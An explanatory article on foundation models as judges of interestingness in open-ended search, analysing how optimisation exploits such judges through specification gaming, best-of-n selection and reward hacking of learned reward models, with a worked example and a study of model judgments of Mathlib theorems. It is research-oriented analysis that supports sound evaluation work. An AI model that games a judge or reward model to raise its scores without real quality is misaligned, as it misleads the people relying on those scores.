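# Language and Vision Models as Judges of Interestingness in Open-Ended Search: Can the Search Game Them?

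## What it means to let a model decide what is interesting

Open-ended search is computer search designed to keep producing things that an observer finds new and worthwhile, with no final goal. These products, called artefacts, can be practice tasks for a robot, game environments, images, mathematical conjectures or simulated life forms. The usual inspiration is biological evolution, which has produced new forms for billions of years without aiming at any of them. A program that imitates evolution can generate far more artefacts than anyone has time to look at, so it needs a way to choose which ones to keep and build on.

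For decades, either a hand-written formula or a person at a screen decided what was interesting. Since 2023, several research groups have used foundation models instead, which are large neural networks trained on broad data, such as language models and vision-language models. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, says that researchers now usually delegate this judgment to a hand-picked formula or a language model without knowing whether either matches what people value. Search programs have long exploited flaws in formulas. A model trained on human writing and pictures may have flaws too, and a search that keeps whatever the model scores highly has many chances to find them.

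### Evolution with a written goal

Evolutionary search borrows replication, variation and selection from biology. The program stores a population of candidate designs, copies some of them, changes the copies at random, tests the results and uses the best as parents of the next generation. The best designs are normally those that score highest on a fitness function, a metric that a researcher defines beforehand. For a walking robot, the metric might be the distance it covers before falling.

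*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases in which evolved solutions scored well on such a metric without doing what the researcher intended. In one, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures built from connected blocks and scored each by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but got tall, rigid towers that fell over, some of which somersaulted to carry the speed further. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring.

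Speed over the ground was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target. How quickly this happens depends on selection pressure, meaning how strongly the search favours high-scoring candidates. Pressure grows with the number of candidates compared, the number of generations and the freedom to vary the designs. Sims let body and controller evolve together. If he had fixed a low, flat body and evolved only the controller, the search could not have produced the falling tower.

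### Rewarding difference instead of progress

A fitness function can also fail by leading the search into a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011) showed this in *Abandoning Objectives* by evolving small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through mazes. When they rewarded closeness to the exit, the search got stuck in corridors that ran near the exit but did not connect to it. The search solved the harder of two mazes in 3 of 40 runs, about as often as random selection did (4 of 40).

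They then dropped the exit from the score altogether. Their method, novelty search, rewards a candidate only for behaving unlike earlier ones. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)) / k

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviours most similar to the candidate's, drawn from the current population and an archive of past discoveries. The researcher chooses k and the distance measure, which in the maze was the squared distance between two robots' final positions. Any candidate whose novelty passes a threshold joins the archive. In open-ended search generally, an archive is the growing store of artefacts that the search keeps and uses as starting points. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs because it rewarded robots that reached new corridors but not those stuck in familiar dead ends.

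The same paper also shows the method's best-known weakness. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could wander into empty space, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 when the search rewarded closeness to the exit. Stopping at a new spot out there counted as novel and required no knowledge of the maze. Even with the walls in place, the search could have continued indefinitely after reaching the exit, evolving robots that stop at slightly different points. The formula would count each one as new, but Lehman and Stanley concede that a person watching would be underwhelmed.

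Quality-diversity search, a partial remedy, is evolutionary search that keeps the best example found of each of many different kinds. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced its best-known form, MAP-Elites, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the procedure. The researcher picks some features, such as a robot's height and number of legs, and divides each feature's range into steps to form a grid of cells. The program fills some cells with random designs. It then repeatedly picks a stored design, alters it slightly, measures the features and fitness of the result, and stores it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a less fit design. Robots that differ only in colour share a cell. Someone must still specify in advance both which differences matter and how to measure quality, and either formula could be wrong.

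### Formulas for interestingness, and a model in their place

Researchers had candidate measures of interestingness, but none that could separate a worthwhile difference from a trivial one. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) review the main candidates and the flaw in each. The simplest measure rewards rarity, so something is more interesting the less often a learner has met it. In a small world, the learner ends up visiting everything equally often and stops learning. In a large world, nearly everything is rare, so the result depends entirely on which things the designer treats as the same.

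A learner rewarded for prediction error should seek out unexplored ground, but it will also seek out pure noise, a difficulty known as the noisy TV problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent an action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although agents that ran for long enough sometimes still learned to reach the goal reliably. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports a cleaner measurement on a grid where half the cells emit noise and half are predictable. After 35,000 steps, an agent rewarded for raw prediction error still had an average error of 7.1 on the predictable cells, compared with 2.9 for an agent rewarded for improving its predictions.

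Rewarding improvement, usually called learning progress, solves the television problem because no learner gets better at predicting noise. But Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that progress can be measured only after the learner has made the effort, whereas an open-ended search has to choose what to try beforehand. Much of what can be learned is also dull. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) give the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations, learning a little each time. Simple formulas also do poorly in abstract domains. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), a study of programs that invent mathematical definitions, a plain novelty formula recovered known concepts about as poorly as random scores did.

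People, on the other hand, recognise a dull task at once, even if they cannot define dullness. Zhang and colleagues argued that foundation models had learned much of this ability from their training text, because people constantly write about what interests or bores them. They therefore asked a language model which tasks were worthwhile and new, and called a model used this way a model of interestingness. The same paper cites Goodhart's law as an objection to the older formulas. Judge model is a broader term for any foundation model whose verdict or score decides what a search keeps, trains on or copies.

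Some judge models don't answer in words. A vision-language model can represent a picture as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Similar pictures, and texts that describe them, have embeddings that are close together. A search can then score an image, or a frame from an artificial life simulation such as Lenia, by its closeness to a phrase or its distance from everything already in the archive. The second method is novelty search with a learned distance measure instead of one written by a researcher.

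Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that the substitution works in practice but question how far it can be taken. What a person would benefit from learning next may not benefit a machine, because the two learn so differently. A language model also has no special access to the limits of its own knowledge, so its judgment relies on an external heuristic. Finally, it is unclear whether the model can tell promising directions from dead ends in fields that human intuition has not yet explored. This last doubt matters most for open-ended search, which is meant to reach such fields.

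### Open-ended to whom?

Researchers have not settled on a definition of open-endedness. The most useful one for thinking about judges comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system is open-ended, from the perspective of an observer, if the sequence of artefacts it produces is both novel and learnable. The observer studies the artefacts so far and tries to predict later ones. Write L(t, T) for the observer's expected error on artefact number T after seeing the first t. The two conditions are then:

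- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later artefact T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T). Something harder to predict is always still to come.
- Learnability: L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T. Having seen more of the history always helps.

The noisy television does not meet this definition. An observer soon learns the statistics of static, and after that nothing about it is novel. If someone keeps switching the set to unrelated random channels, the novelty continues, but past channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

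Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find the designs novel but cannot learn from them, a student of aerospace engineering finds them novel and learns from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of the subject understands them all and finds nothing new. Of the three, only the student would count the system as open-ended. Interestingness enters this definition through the observer's choice of how to measure error, which determines which features of an artefact are worth predicting, though the formal conditions do not use the word "interesting". *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the definition but notes that it introduces subjectivity. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) argues that a rigorous definition is still missing and proposes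 a quantitative one, in which an environment is open-ended if continual improvement in performance requires a learner to keep acquiring information at a rate that does not vanish.

Hughes and colleagues consider human observers the most important. Since people cannot inspect every artefact a system produces, the paper suggests a proxy observer, a component that steers the system towards what the real observer would find novel and learnable, and it names foundation models as good candidates. A judge model is such a proxy, so a search can be open-ended for the judge and tedious for the people it stands in for, or the reverse.

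### Filter, generator, score

The amount of pressure a search can put on a judge depends on where in the program the judge sits.

A model used as a filter picks the items worth pursuing from a list made elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues began this way, with a fixed set of tasks in a simplified version of the game Minecraft. A filter's mistakes can waste training time on dull tasks. But the program cannot rewrite the tasks to get them past the model, so the filter can select nothing worse than the worst task already on the list.

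As a generator, the model writes the candidates itself, whether new tasks, new code or altered versions of an existing text. Hughes and colleagues note that language models suit this work because they can make meaningful changes, whereas older programs changed symbols at random. The model's tendencies shape the search before anything is judged, because the search can't consider candidates the model never proposes. A generator gives the search no score to maximize, so there is less to exploit. The more likely problem is that the model proposes too narrow a range of candidates.

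When the model serves as a score, it gives each candidate a number, and the search breeds from the highest-scoring candidates for as many generations as the budget allows. Ground speed had this role in Sims's experiment, and it is the role that puts the most pressure on the judge. Many systems combine roles. If one model both writes and grades the candidates, it may well have the same blind spot in both tasks, and nothing inside the program will reveal it.

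### Error, collapse and exploit

Most mistakes that judge models make are not exploits. Some are random errors, where the model overrates one dull image and underrates a good one, with no pattern that a search could exploit. Choosing the top scorers then yields artefacts somewhat worse than their scores suggest, but normally still better than choosing at random. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an error that is the same for every candidate does no harm, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) draws on earlier work to make a similar distinction between benign drift of a proxy and optimisation that targets the gap between the proxy and real quality.

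Collapse happens when a search keeps producing the same few forms because the judge keeps favouring them. A search might fill its archive with symmetrical, brightly coloured spirals, any one of which people would be glad to see once. The judge favours too narrow a range of forms, even though it has not overrated any single spiral. The remedy is to add variety, for instance through the cells of a quality-diversity archive.

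An exploit is an artefact that the search reached because the judge scores it highly, though the people the judge represents would not value it. Another case from Lehman and colleagues' collection shows how to recognise one. Peter Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump, and scored each by how far above the ground its initially lowest block rose. Some very tall creatures suddenly scored almost ten times better. When Krcah watched them, he saw that they weren't jumping. Each had a heavy head on a long pole, and it kicked its foot upwards and toppled over head first.

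The test for an exploit generalises what Krcah did. As selection pressure rises, the judge's score must go up while a human reference (choices or ratings by people that the search did not optimise) stays flat or falls. The artefacts must also have an identifiable property that earns the score but that people do not value. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines the related idea of reward hacking more strictly, as a shift towards outputs that raise the proxy while real quality falls. In open-ended search, a flat human rating is already a failure, because the purpose is to keep finding worthwhile things. Wahi describes a flat case with a language model as judge. Automatically revising a prompt raised the pass rate for the quality of the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the revised prompt adopted the judge's favoured vocabulary, but the system's precision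 at finding actual defects did not change.

The test does not depend on whether the search intended to cheat, because keeping the high scorers is enough to make an initially rare flaw more common. A single silly artefact with a high score proves little, because random error also produces such artefacts. The informative comparison is between artefacts selected under strong pressure and artefacts produced by the same generator under weak or no selection pressure. If the property that fools the judge is much more common in the first group, and people like that group no better, selection has exploited a weakness in the judge.

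## How search can exploit a learned judge, and why interestingness might resist it

The simplest search that optimizes against a judge's scores is best-of-n selection. A generator produces n candidates, the judge scores each one, and the search keeps the top scorer. The search doesn't breed candidates or keep an archive, so we can work out how a flaw in the judge affects the result with simple arithmetic.

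### A worked example

In a simple model, each candidate has a true value, meaning how much people would value it, and the judge's score is that value plus an error. Value and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. Because value and error vary equally, a candidate's expected true value is half its score.

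The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The winner's expected score is then 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5, and its expected true value is about 1.8. With 10,000 candidates, the highest draw averages 3.85, which gives an expected score of 5.4 and an expected true value of 2.7. As the number of candidates grows, the judge overrates the winner by more, but the winner's expected true value also rises.

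If the judge also has a loophole that gives one candidate in 1,000 an undeserved bonus of 10, regardless of its true value, a batch of 100 contains such a candidate about 9.5% of the time. When it does, that candidate almost always wins, and its expected true value is 0, the population average. The winner's expected true value therefore falls to 0.905 × 1.77, or about 1.6. A batch of 10,000 contains about ten such candidates, and one of them practically always wins. The search is then choosing the best of ten, with an expected true value of about 1.1.

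| Candidates compared | Score, no loophole | True value, no loophole | Score, with loophole | True value, with loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 12.1 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |

True value reaches its minimum of about 0.6 near n = 2,500, where a typical batch holds only two or three candidates that use the loophole. It then recovers, because the search starts to find good candidates among those that use the loophole. But the other 999 of every 1,000 candidates are wasted, so a search through 100,000 does only as well as a search through 100 with no loophole.

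The damage depends on the size of the bonus and how many candidates get it. If the bonus were 1 instead of 10, a loophole candidate would win a batch of 10,000 only about 1% of the time. If the bonus stayed at 10 but only one candidate in a million had it, a batch of 10,000 would contain one about 1% of the time. Errors do harm only if they are large and the search can reach them. Evolution can reach further than random sampling, because a candidate with a trace of the rewarded property may earn a small bonus, become a parent and have offspring with more of it. A flaw's frequency in random samples can therefore understate the risk.

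In this example the loophole candidates are as good as any others on average. If they are worse, selection can give worse results than choosing at random. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an invented case with three possible outputs. Two are common, each with probability 0.49. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, and their rewards are 0.62 and 0.48. The third has probability 0.02 and an acceptability of 0.4, but a spurious feature raises its reward to 0.64. The reward ranks the common outputs correctly, so a check on ordinary samples would look reassuring. A random pick has an average acceptability of 0.74. Picking the highest-reward output from 10 samples raises that to about 0.81, but picking from 100 lowers it to about 0.47, because the rare output is among the 100 samples 87% of the time.

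### Which errors get worse under pressure

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted Goodhart failures into four kinds. The ordinary gap between the winner's score and its value is a regressional failure, which occurs because selecting high scores also selects errors that happen to raise the score. The loophole is closer to an extremal failure, in which a relationship that holds among ordinary candidates breaks down among extreme ones. A causal failure occurs when the search changes something that accompanies value without causing it, as when the revised prompt in Wahi's experiment gained words that the judge scored highly. An adversarial failure requires another agent that learns what the proxy rewards and acts on it. A language model that writes candidates to score well with a known judge might come close to being such an agent.

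How much harm comes from optimising against a learned judge depends largely on how often the judge makes very large errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes three regimes. If the true goal has a heavier tail than the error, so that extreme value is more common than extreme error, optimisation stays useful and Goodhart's law is benign. As the error's tail gets heavier, optimisation first becomes useless (the weak regime) and then harmful (the strong regime). This gives some hope for open-ended search, where a few discoveries may be worth vastly more than the rest, although a judge would still have to recognise them.

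In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyse the case where true value has an upper limit and errors are independent of it. With normally distributed errors, huge errors are so rare that an extreme score almost always belongs to a very good candidate, and best-of-n keeps improving towards the best value possible. With Laplace errors, where huge errors are less rare, the winner's value levels off above the average. With heavy-tailed errors, such as Student's t errors, an extreme score carries no information once n is large enough, so the winner is no better on average than a candidate picked at random.

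Their central formula shows why ordinary tests of a judge can miss the danger. Let Q(u) be the average true value of candidates whose score stands at quantile u, so that Q(0.99) describes those that outscore 99% of the rest. The expected true value of the best of N is:

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

The weight N · u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1 as N grows. At N = 64, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores, so a judge could be right about 99% of candidates and still choose badly. Gui and colleagues prove that V can fall only if Q decreases somewhere, and that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until N approaches 1/δ. A loophole that one candidate in 1,000 can use starts to matter at around 1,000 candidates. A trial with 50 candidates would probably miss it, and no trial can establish that a larger search is safe.

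The formula uses only the ranking of scores, so capping scores at 10 does not by itself protect against inflated ones. An undeserved 10 still outranks an accurate 9, just as 12.1 outranks 5.4.

The case most relevant to strange artefacts is a judge whose errors are larger for some candidates than for others. If the judge's scores are most erratic for the worst candidates, even normally distributed errors can make selection worse than chance, because those candidates get the most extreme scores, high as well as low. Gui and colleagues simulated this and found the predicted decline, in one case with a judge whose rank accuracy was still 0.83. A language or vision model could plausibly behave this way in an open-ended search, scoring competent, familiar work consistently and garbled or bizarre work erratically.

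### Learned rewards under pressure

Most of the experimental evidence concerns reward models, which are neural networks that learn from choices between pairs of answers and then score a language model's output. In the standard experiment, Leo Gao and colleagues (2023) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained proxy models on its choices, and optimised against the proxies. They measured how far optimisation moved the system's outputs from where they started using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, K. The gold reward rose roughly with the square root of K, then declined. For best-of-n, which keeps the candidate the proxy scores highest out of n, K equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with the number of candidates.

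That work left open how much search a given amount of training data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt, a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. The smaller of the two terms inside the brackets sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. For best-of-n, the useful number of candidates therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. More data raises the ceiling slowly, by only about 37% when going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 with p = 1.

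To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and had each one choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The best gold reward each proxy could reach closely followed the square root of log M, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxies. The result held when they added noise to the training choices. They have not yet tested it with human preferences, so the result shows only how well one model can stand in for another.

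Gui and colleagues looked for exploitation of 13 reward models on five tasks, using public data where a program or an answer key could check correctness. Each question had 32 answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as the average answer. In the other six, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth was worse than average. Picking the best of 32 programs with the Starling-7B model lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points compared with a random pick. With the much larger Nemotron-340B, the drop was 7.6 points.

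A second experiment used 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the Tulu reward model was given both question and answer, choosing from more answers did not reliably reduce correctness. When it was given the answer alone, correctness peaked when it chose from 4 answers and was 6 points lower when it chose from 256. The decline was no longer reliable when the researchers kept the usual conversation format and only masked the question. The unusual format may therefore have contributed to the decline. If so, giving a judge input in an unfamiliar format can be enough to make it exploitable.

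Selection alone can therefore cause reward hacking, but it does so inconsistently, at least at these modest values of n. Training a model against a reward can exploit the reward further. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids the most severe form of Goodhart failure for a broad class of reward distributions, because the reward it can reach grows only as a power of log n. Training that limits average divergence from the original model lacks this protection.

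### Clune's case for a learned judge

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia who co-wrote the MAP-Elites and OMNI papers, is the best-known advocate of using models to judge interestingness. The OMNI paper contains his fullest statement of this view. In it, Zhang, Clune and their colleagues reject the existing formulas for interestingness and expect any attempt to write a better one to disappoint. They compare people's sense of what is interesting to Justice Potter Stewart's line "I know it when I see it", and use a language model to supply that sense. Clune discussed open-ended search again in an interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Jeff Clune* (2025).

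The OMNI paper quotes Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A model's verdict becomes a target as soon as a search depends on it, so using a learned judge makes sense only if there is some reason to expect its verdicts to stay reliable longer than other measures. Three plausible reasons are that the verdict changes during the search, that the judge may be used only to filter candidates, and that human taste is broad.

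### A verdict that moves with the archive

A measure of ground speed gives the same falling tower the same score every time, whereas a judge of interestingness compares each candidate with what the search already has. In OMNI, the prompt lists the tasks that the agent already does well, and the model predicts which others would be interesting to learn next. Once the agent has learned a task, the model may no longer rate it as interesting, so the search doesn't benefit from repeating a successful artefact.

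Comparing each candidate with the archive protects the search against repeating an artefact, but the search can still use the same trick to produce new ones. The judge's verdict is a function f(x, A) of the candidate x and the archive A. The archive changes but f stays the same, so a search can learn what f rewards across many archives. Novelty search has this weakness. In Lehman and Stanley's maze without outer walls, each spot in the empty space was rewarded only once, but there were endless spots. Similarly, a model that overrates, say, elaborate descriptions could overrate each new one.

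In Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, the observer's predictions change as artefacts arrive, but a footnote specifies that the observer must fix in advance how it measures error, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise it could discard the system's artefacts, substitute its own and call almost anything open-ended. A search can exploit this fixed standard even while the observer keeps learning.

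A verdict that changes as the archive grows helps less the more variants a loophole allows. If all the artefacts that exploit the loophole look alike to the judge, the rest will score low once the first is in the archive, and the search wastes only one place. If the loophole allows endless variants that look different to the judge, the archive offers little defence. It may even spread the problem, because the search draws its next starting points from the archive.

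### Filtering compared with maximising

A yes-or-no verdict gives a search less to optimize than a numerical score does, which limits the damage from a loophole but gives up some good candidates. Suppose a filter passes the top 10% of candidates in the worked example and the search picks one of these at random. About 1% of those that pass use the loophole, so the pick has an expected true value of about 1.2, however many candidates the generator makes. Without the loophole, this would be worse than taking the best of 100, which yields 1.8. With the loophole, it is better than taking the best of 10,000, which yields 1.1.

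That limit holds for a single round. If the candidates that pass become parents, the loophole's advantage compounds. Candidates that use the loophole always pass, while others pass 10% of the time, so each round multiplies the odds in favour of the loophole by ten. Starting from odds of about 1 to 1,000, half of the survivors use the loophole after three rounds and about 91% do after four. This assumes that offspring always inherit the loophole and that other offspring are no more likely to pass than fresh candidates. If offspring also inherit real merit, the loophole spreads more slowly. The filter argument is therefore strong for a fixed list of tasks but much weaker for a system that breeds from the candidates the judge approves.

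### Broad taste and shared blind spots

Hand-written formulas have loopholes because they measure so little. Sims's formula measured only speed, whereas a model trained on millions of human opinions could also recognize that the creature was a falling tower. In the terms of the worked example, broad knowledge should make loopholes rarer and bonuses smaller, and either change lets a search run longer before it does harm. This seems the best of the three arguments, but it doesn't rule out loopholes, and only experiments can show how rare the remaining ones are.

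The loopholes that remain are hard to remove by asking the judge again. Suppose that the search scores each candidate ten times, with fresh random error each time, and averages the results. Without a loophole, averaging raises the expected true value of the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates from 2.7 to 3.7. With the loophole, the true value rises only from 1.1 to 1.4, because the bonus of 10 appears in all ten scores and averaging doesn't reduce it. Agreement between repeated verdicts shows that the judge is consistent, but a judge with a blind spot can consistently make the same mistake.

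A search can replace its judge as it runs, and a different model might not have the same blind spot, but models trained on similar data may share weaknesses. Six of the 13 reward models that Gui and colleagues tested went wrong on the same coding task, though the study does not show that they overrated the same programs. Vision models have a longer record of being fooled. When Clune (2023) gave the talk *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms* at MIT, his host recalled Clune's earlier work on evolved images that fooled classifiers and said Clune thought the problem was probably still unsolved.

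### Judging what nobody has seen before

A model of past human taste may also reject good things because they are unfamiliar, which is an error of judgment rather than an exploit. The ceiling derived by Aouad and colleagues suggests how serious this could be. If none of the comparisons behind a judge bear on the new material, p is 0, so the logarithm and the gain from selection are also 0. The formula is only an analogy here, because a foundation model's knowledge is much richer than a list of comparisons. But it shows that a lot of data does not help if none of it is relevant.

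Some of Clune's own examples also suggest this. He argued at MIT that funding better abacuses could never have produced the modern computer, because it depended on vacuum tubes, which people had invented for other purposes. He also described a MAP-Elites grid with a cell for a six-legged robot that walks without its feet touching the ground. His team thought this was impossible and assumed the cell's good score was a bug until they saw the robot do it. A judge that rejected whatever seemed wrong would have discarded the result. But vacuum tubes did interest people at the time for reasons unrelated to computers, so a judge with broad criteria for interestingness could have kept them.

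Herrmann and Schmidhuber define interestingness without relying on human taste, as expected future compression progress: how much more briefly a learner could describe its experience if it put more effort into an object. Let Kʳ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints the string x within r steps. When r is small, a million binary digits of π look random, and the shortest program has to contain the digits themselves. With enough steps, a short program can calculate them, so Kʳ(x) drops sharply. Each drop reflects structure that the learner could find by computing for longer.

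Now let B be the compressed record of everything the learner knows and o a new object, and join them into a single string Bo. If o is noise, it adds length that no amount of computing removes. If it has a pattern of its own, the string shortens somewhat. In the most interesting case, o and B help to compress each other, as when a new observation reveals the rule behind many old ones. After R steps of effort, the interestingness of o is the shortening still to come:

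I(o) = E[ Kᴿ(Bo) − K(Bo) | progress observed so far ]

K(Bo) is the shortest possible length with no time limit. Nobody can compute it in general, so the learner has to predict the difference from the progress it has already seen. This prediction makes interestingness a heuristic, and it answers the objection that learning progress can be measured only after the learner has made the effort.

The main theorem relates the probability of another drop to stagnation, the gap since the last drop. Under two of the three prior distributions the paper considers, this probability is about 2^(−s), ignoring logarithmic terms in the exponent, where s is the length of the gap in the theory's units of complexity. Each further unit without progress therefore roughly halves the chance of another drop. The size and number of earlier drops hardly matter, although existing methods often rely on the size of recent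 progress. Under the third prior, which penalises long running times, the learner should expect almost no further progress.

The theory measures time with the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function, so most of its running times are too long for any physical machine. To see whether the pattern holds at a realistic scale, the researchers ran every program up to a set length in three very simple computing systems. One of these, a minimal programming language, had about 2.3 billion such programs, each limited to 100,000 steps. In all three systems, the longer programs had gone without progress, the less further progress they made on average.

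A search guided by this rule could keep working in a field that no person has written about, because it follows the learner's own progress. But the rule does not separate worthwhile structure from dull structure, since rearranging silverware can also yield steady progress. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to make that distinction. A generator might also learn to reveal simple patterns one layer at a time, so that the last discovery is always recent.

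Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that an object's content matters as well as its record of progress, and they compare knowledge of that content to a choice of prior. A judge model would then supply a prior drawn from human experience, which should help most where new artefacts resemble things people already know. They also expect their own rule to fall short for objects with structure at many levels, such as living systems, the weather or the Mandelbrot set. For such objects, a long history of discoveries may predict further discoveries better than the date of the latest one does.

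## Mathematics: how closely model judgments match what people single out

Mathematics is a convenient field for measuring how well a judge model matches human taste, because a theorem, its proof and the earlier results it relies on are all explicit, and mathematicians leave public records of which theorems they think matter. Gangloff compared model judgments with those records. No search optimised against the judge, so the results measure its accuracy only on ordinary material.

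### Three records from one library

The theorems come from Mathlib, a large library that many contributors write together in Lean, a language whose software checks every proof. Gangloff kept the 237,115 theorems that people had written by hand and looked at three ways in which mathematicians single some of them out:

- Marked: the documentation at the top of a file names the theorem among the file's main results (3,205 theorems).
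- Listed: one of four curated lists links to the theorem. They include a well-known list of 100 theorems and the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
- Named: the comment attached to the theorem calls it by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem (1,684 theorems).

Any two of the three records share at most 10% of their combined theorems. None measures interest directly, since a curriculum may include a result because it is easy to teach, and a theorem is more likely to get a name if its author is famous. Gangloff argues that these distortions differ from record to record, so a pattern that holds in all three probably reflects something real.

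The main judge was Qwen2.5-32B, with the larger Llama-3.1-70B as a check. Both date from 2024 and are far behind current frontier models, so a newer judge might do better. Gangloff prompted the models to rate how significant or central working mathematicians would consider a theorem, from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a famous landmark. The score was the average of the digits, weighted by the model's probability for each one. Gangloff hid the theorems' names, which could have revealed how famous the theorems were.

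The alternative to the judge was 15 features that a program can compute as soon as someone has proved a theorem. They include the length of the statement, the ratio of proof length to statement length, the longest chain of earlier results the theorem depends on, and the mix of subfields the proof draws on. Gangloff fitted a weight for each feature and tested the weights on files left out of the fitting. The fitting gave the features an advantage, because the judge had no training on the records.

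The measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random theorem that people singled out above a random one that they didn't. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Gangloff compared theorems only within the same subfield.

| Predictor | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use of the theorem in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Proof length relative to statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
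| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Judge, given the statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

Single proxies do worse than the full set because each captures only one aspect of a theorem. Gangloff points out that relative proof length, for example, overrates a simple claim whose proof takes pages of routine calculation and underrates Euclid's very short proof that there are infinitely many primes. The three records also depend on different aspects. Features of the proof predict marked theorems better than features of the statement do (0.756 against 0.674), but features of the statement predict listed theorems better (0.800 against 0.744). Combining the judge with the features works better than using either alone, so they evidently capture partly different information.

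### Knowledge of the canon

For about 24,000 theorems, Gangloff also gave the judge the full proof. This raised its AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05 on every record, to 0.761 for marked theorems, 0.820 for those on curated lists and 0.794 for named ones. The features scored 0.748, 0.775 and 0.812 on the same theorems. The judge and the features were statistically tied on marked and named theorems, and the judge led by 0.045 on the curated lists. These figures are not comparable with the table, which covers the whole library.

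Gangloff considered whether the judge had only memorized famous statements. If so, its lead should have been largest on the lists of landmark theorems and small or absent on the undergraduate curriculum, and it should also have led on named theorems. Instead, its lead was about the same on all four lists, and it had no lead on named theorems. Gangloff concludes that the judge has learned the canon, meaning the results that mathematicians teach, survey and list as landmarks. This information is about the community, so it can't be derived from features of the theorem itself.

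Remembering a theorem is hard to distinguish from knowing that it belongs to the canon, but a second test suggests that the judge does more than recall. Gangloff tested whether the judge could identify the results that authors had chosen to state in their introductions, using 1,418 preprints posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the judge's release. The judge scored 0.702, slightly better than its 0.674 on papers from 2010 to 2018.

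Knowledge of the canon is of limited use to an open-ended search. The judge was good at predicting which existing theorems curators would later add to the lists, with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.89. But most of those additions were classical results, such as Roth's theorem, that belonged to the canon long before anyone formalised them. A newly invented theorem isn't in the canon yet, so at best the judge can detect that it resembles something famous. A search could exploit this by producing theorems that resemble famous ones but lack their substance.

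### Finer comparisons

The comparisons in the table are fairly easy, because most theorems in a subfield are routine lemmas. A search usually has to choose between similar candidates from the same generator, and Gangloff's harder tests are closer to that task. When the judge compared a singled-out theorem with a lemma from the same file, it preferred the theorem in 65% of pairs. When it predicted which results in a paper later authors would cite, its AUROC was 0.591.

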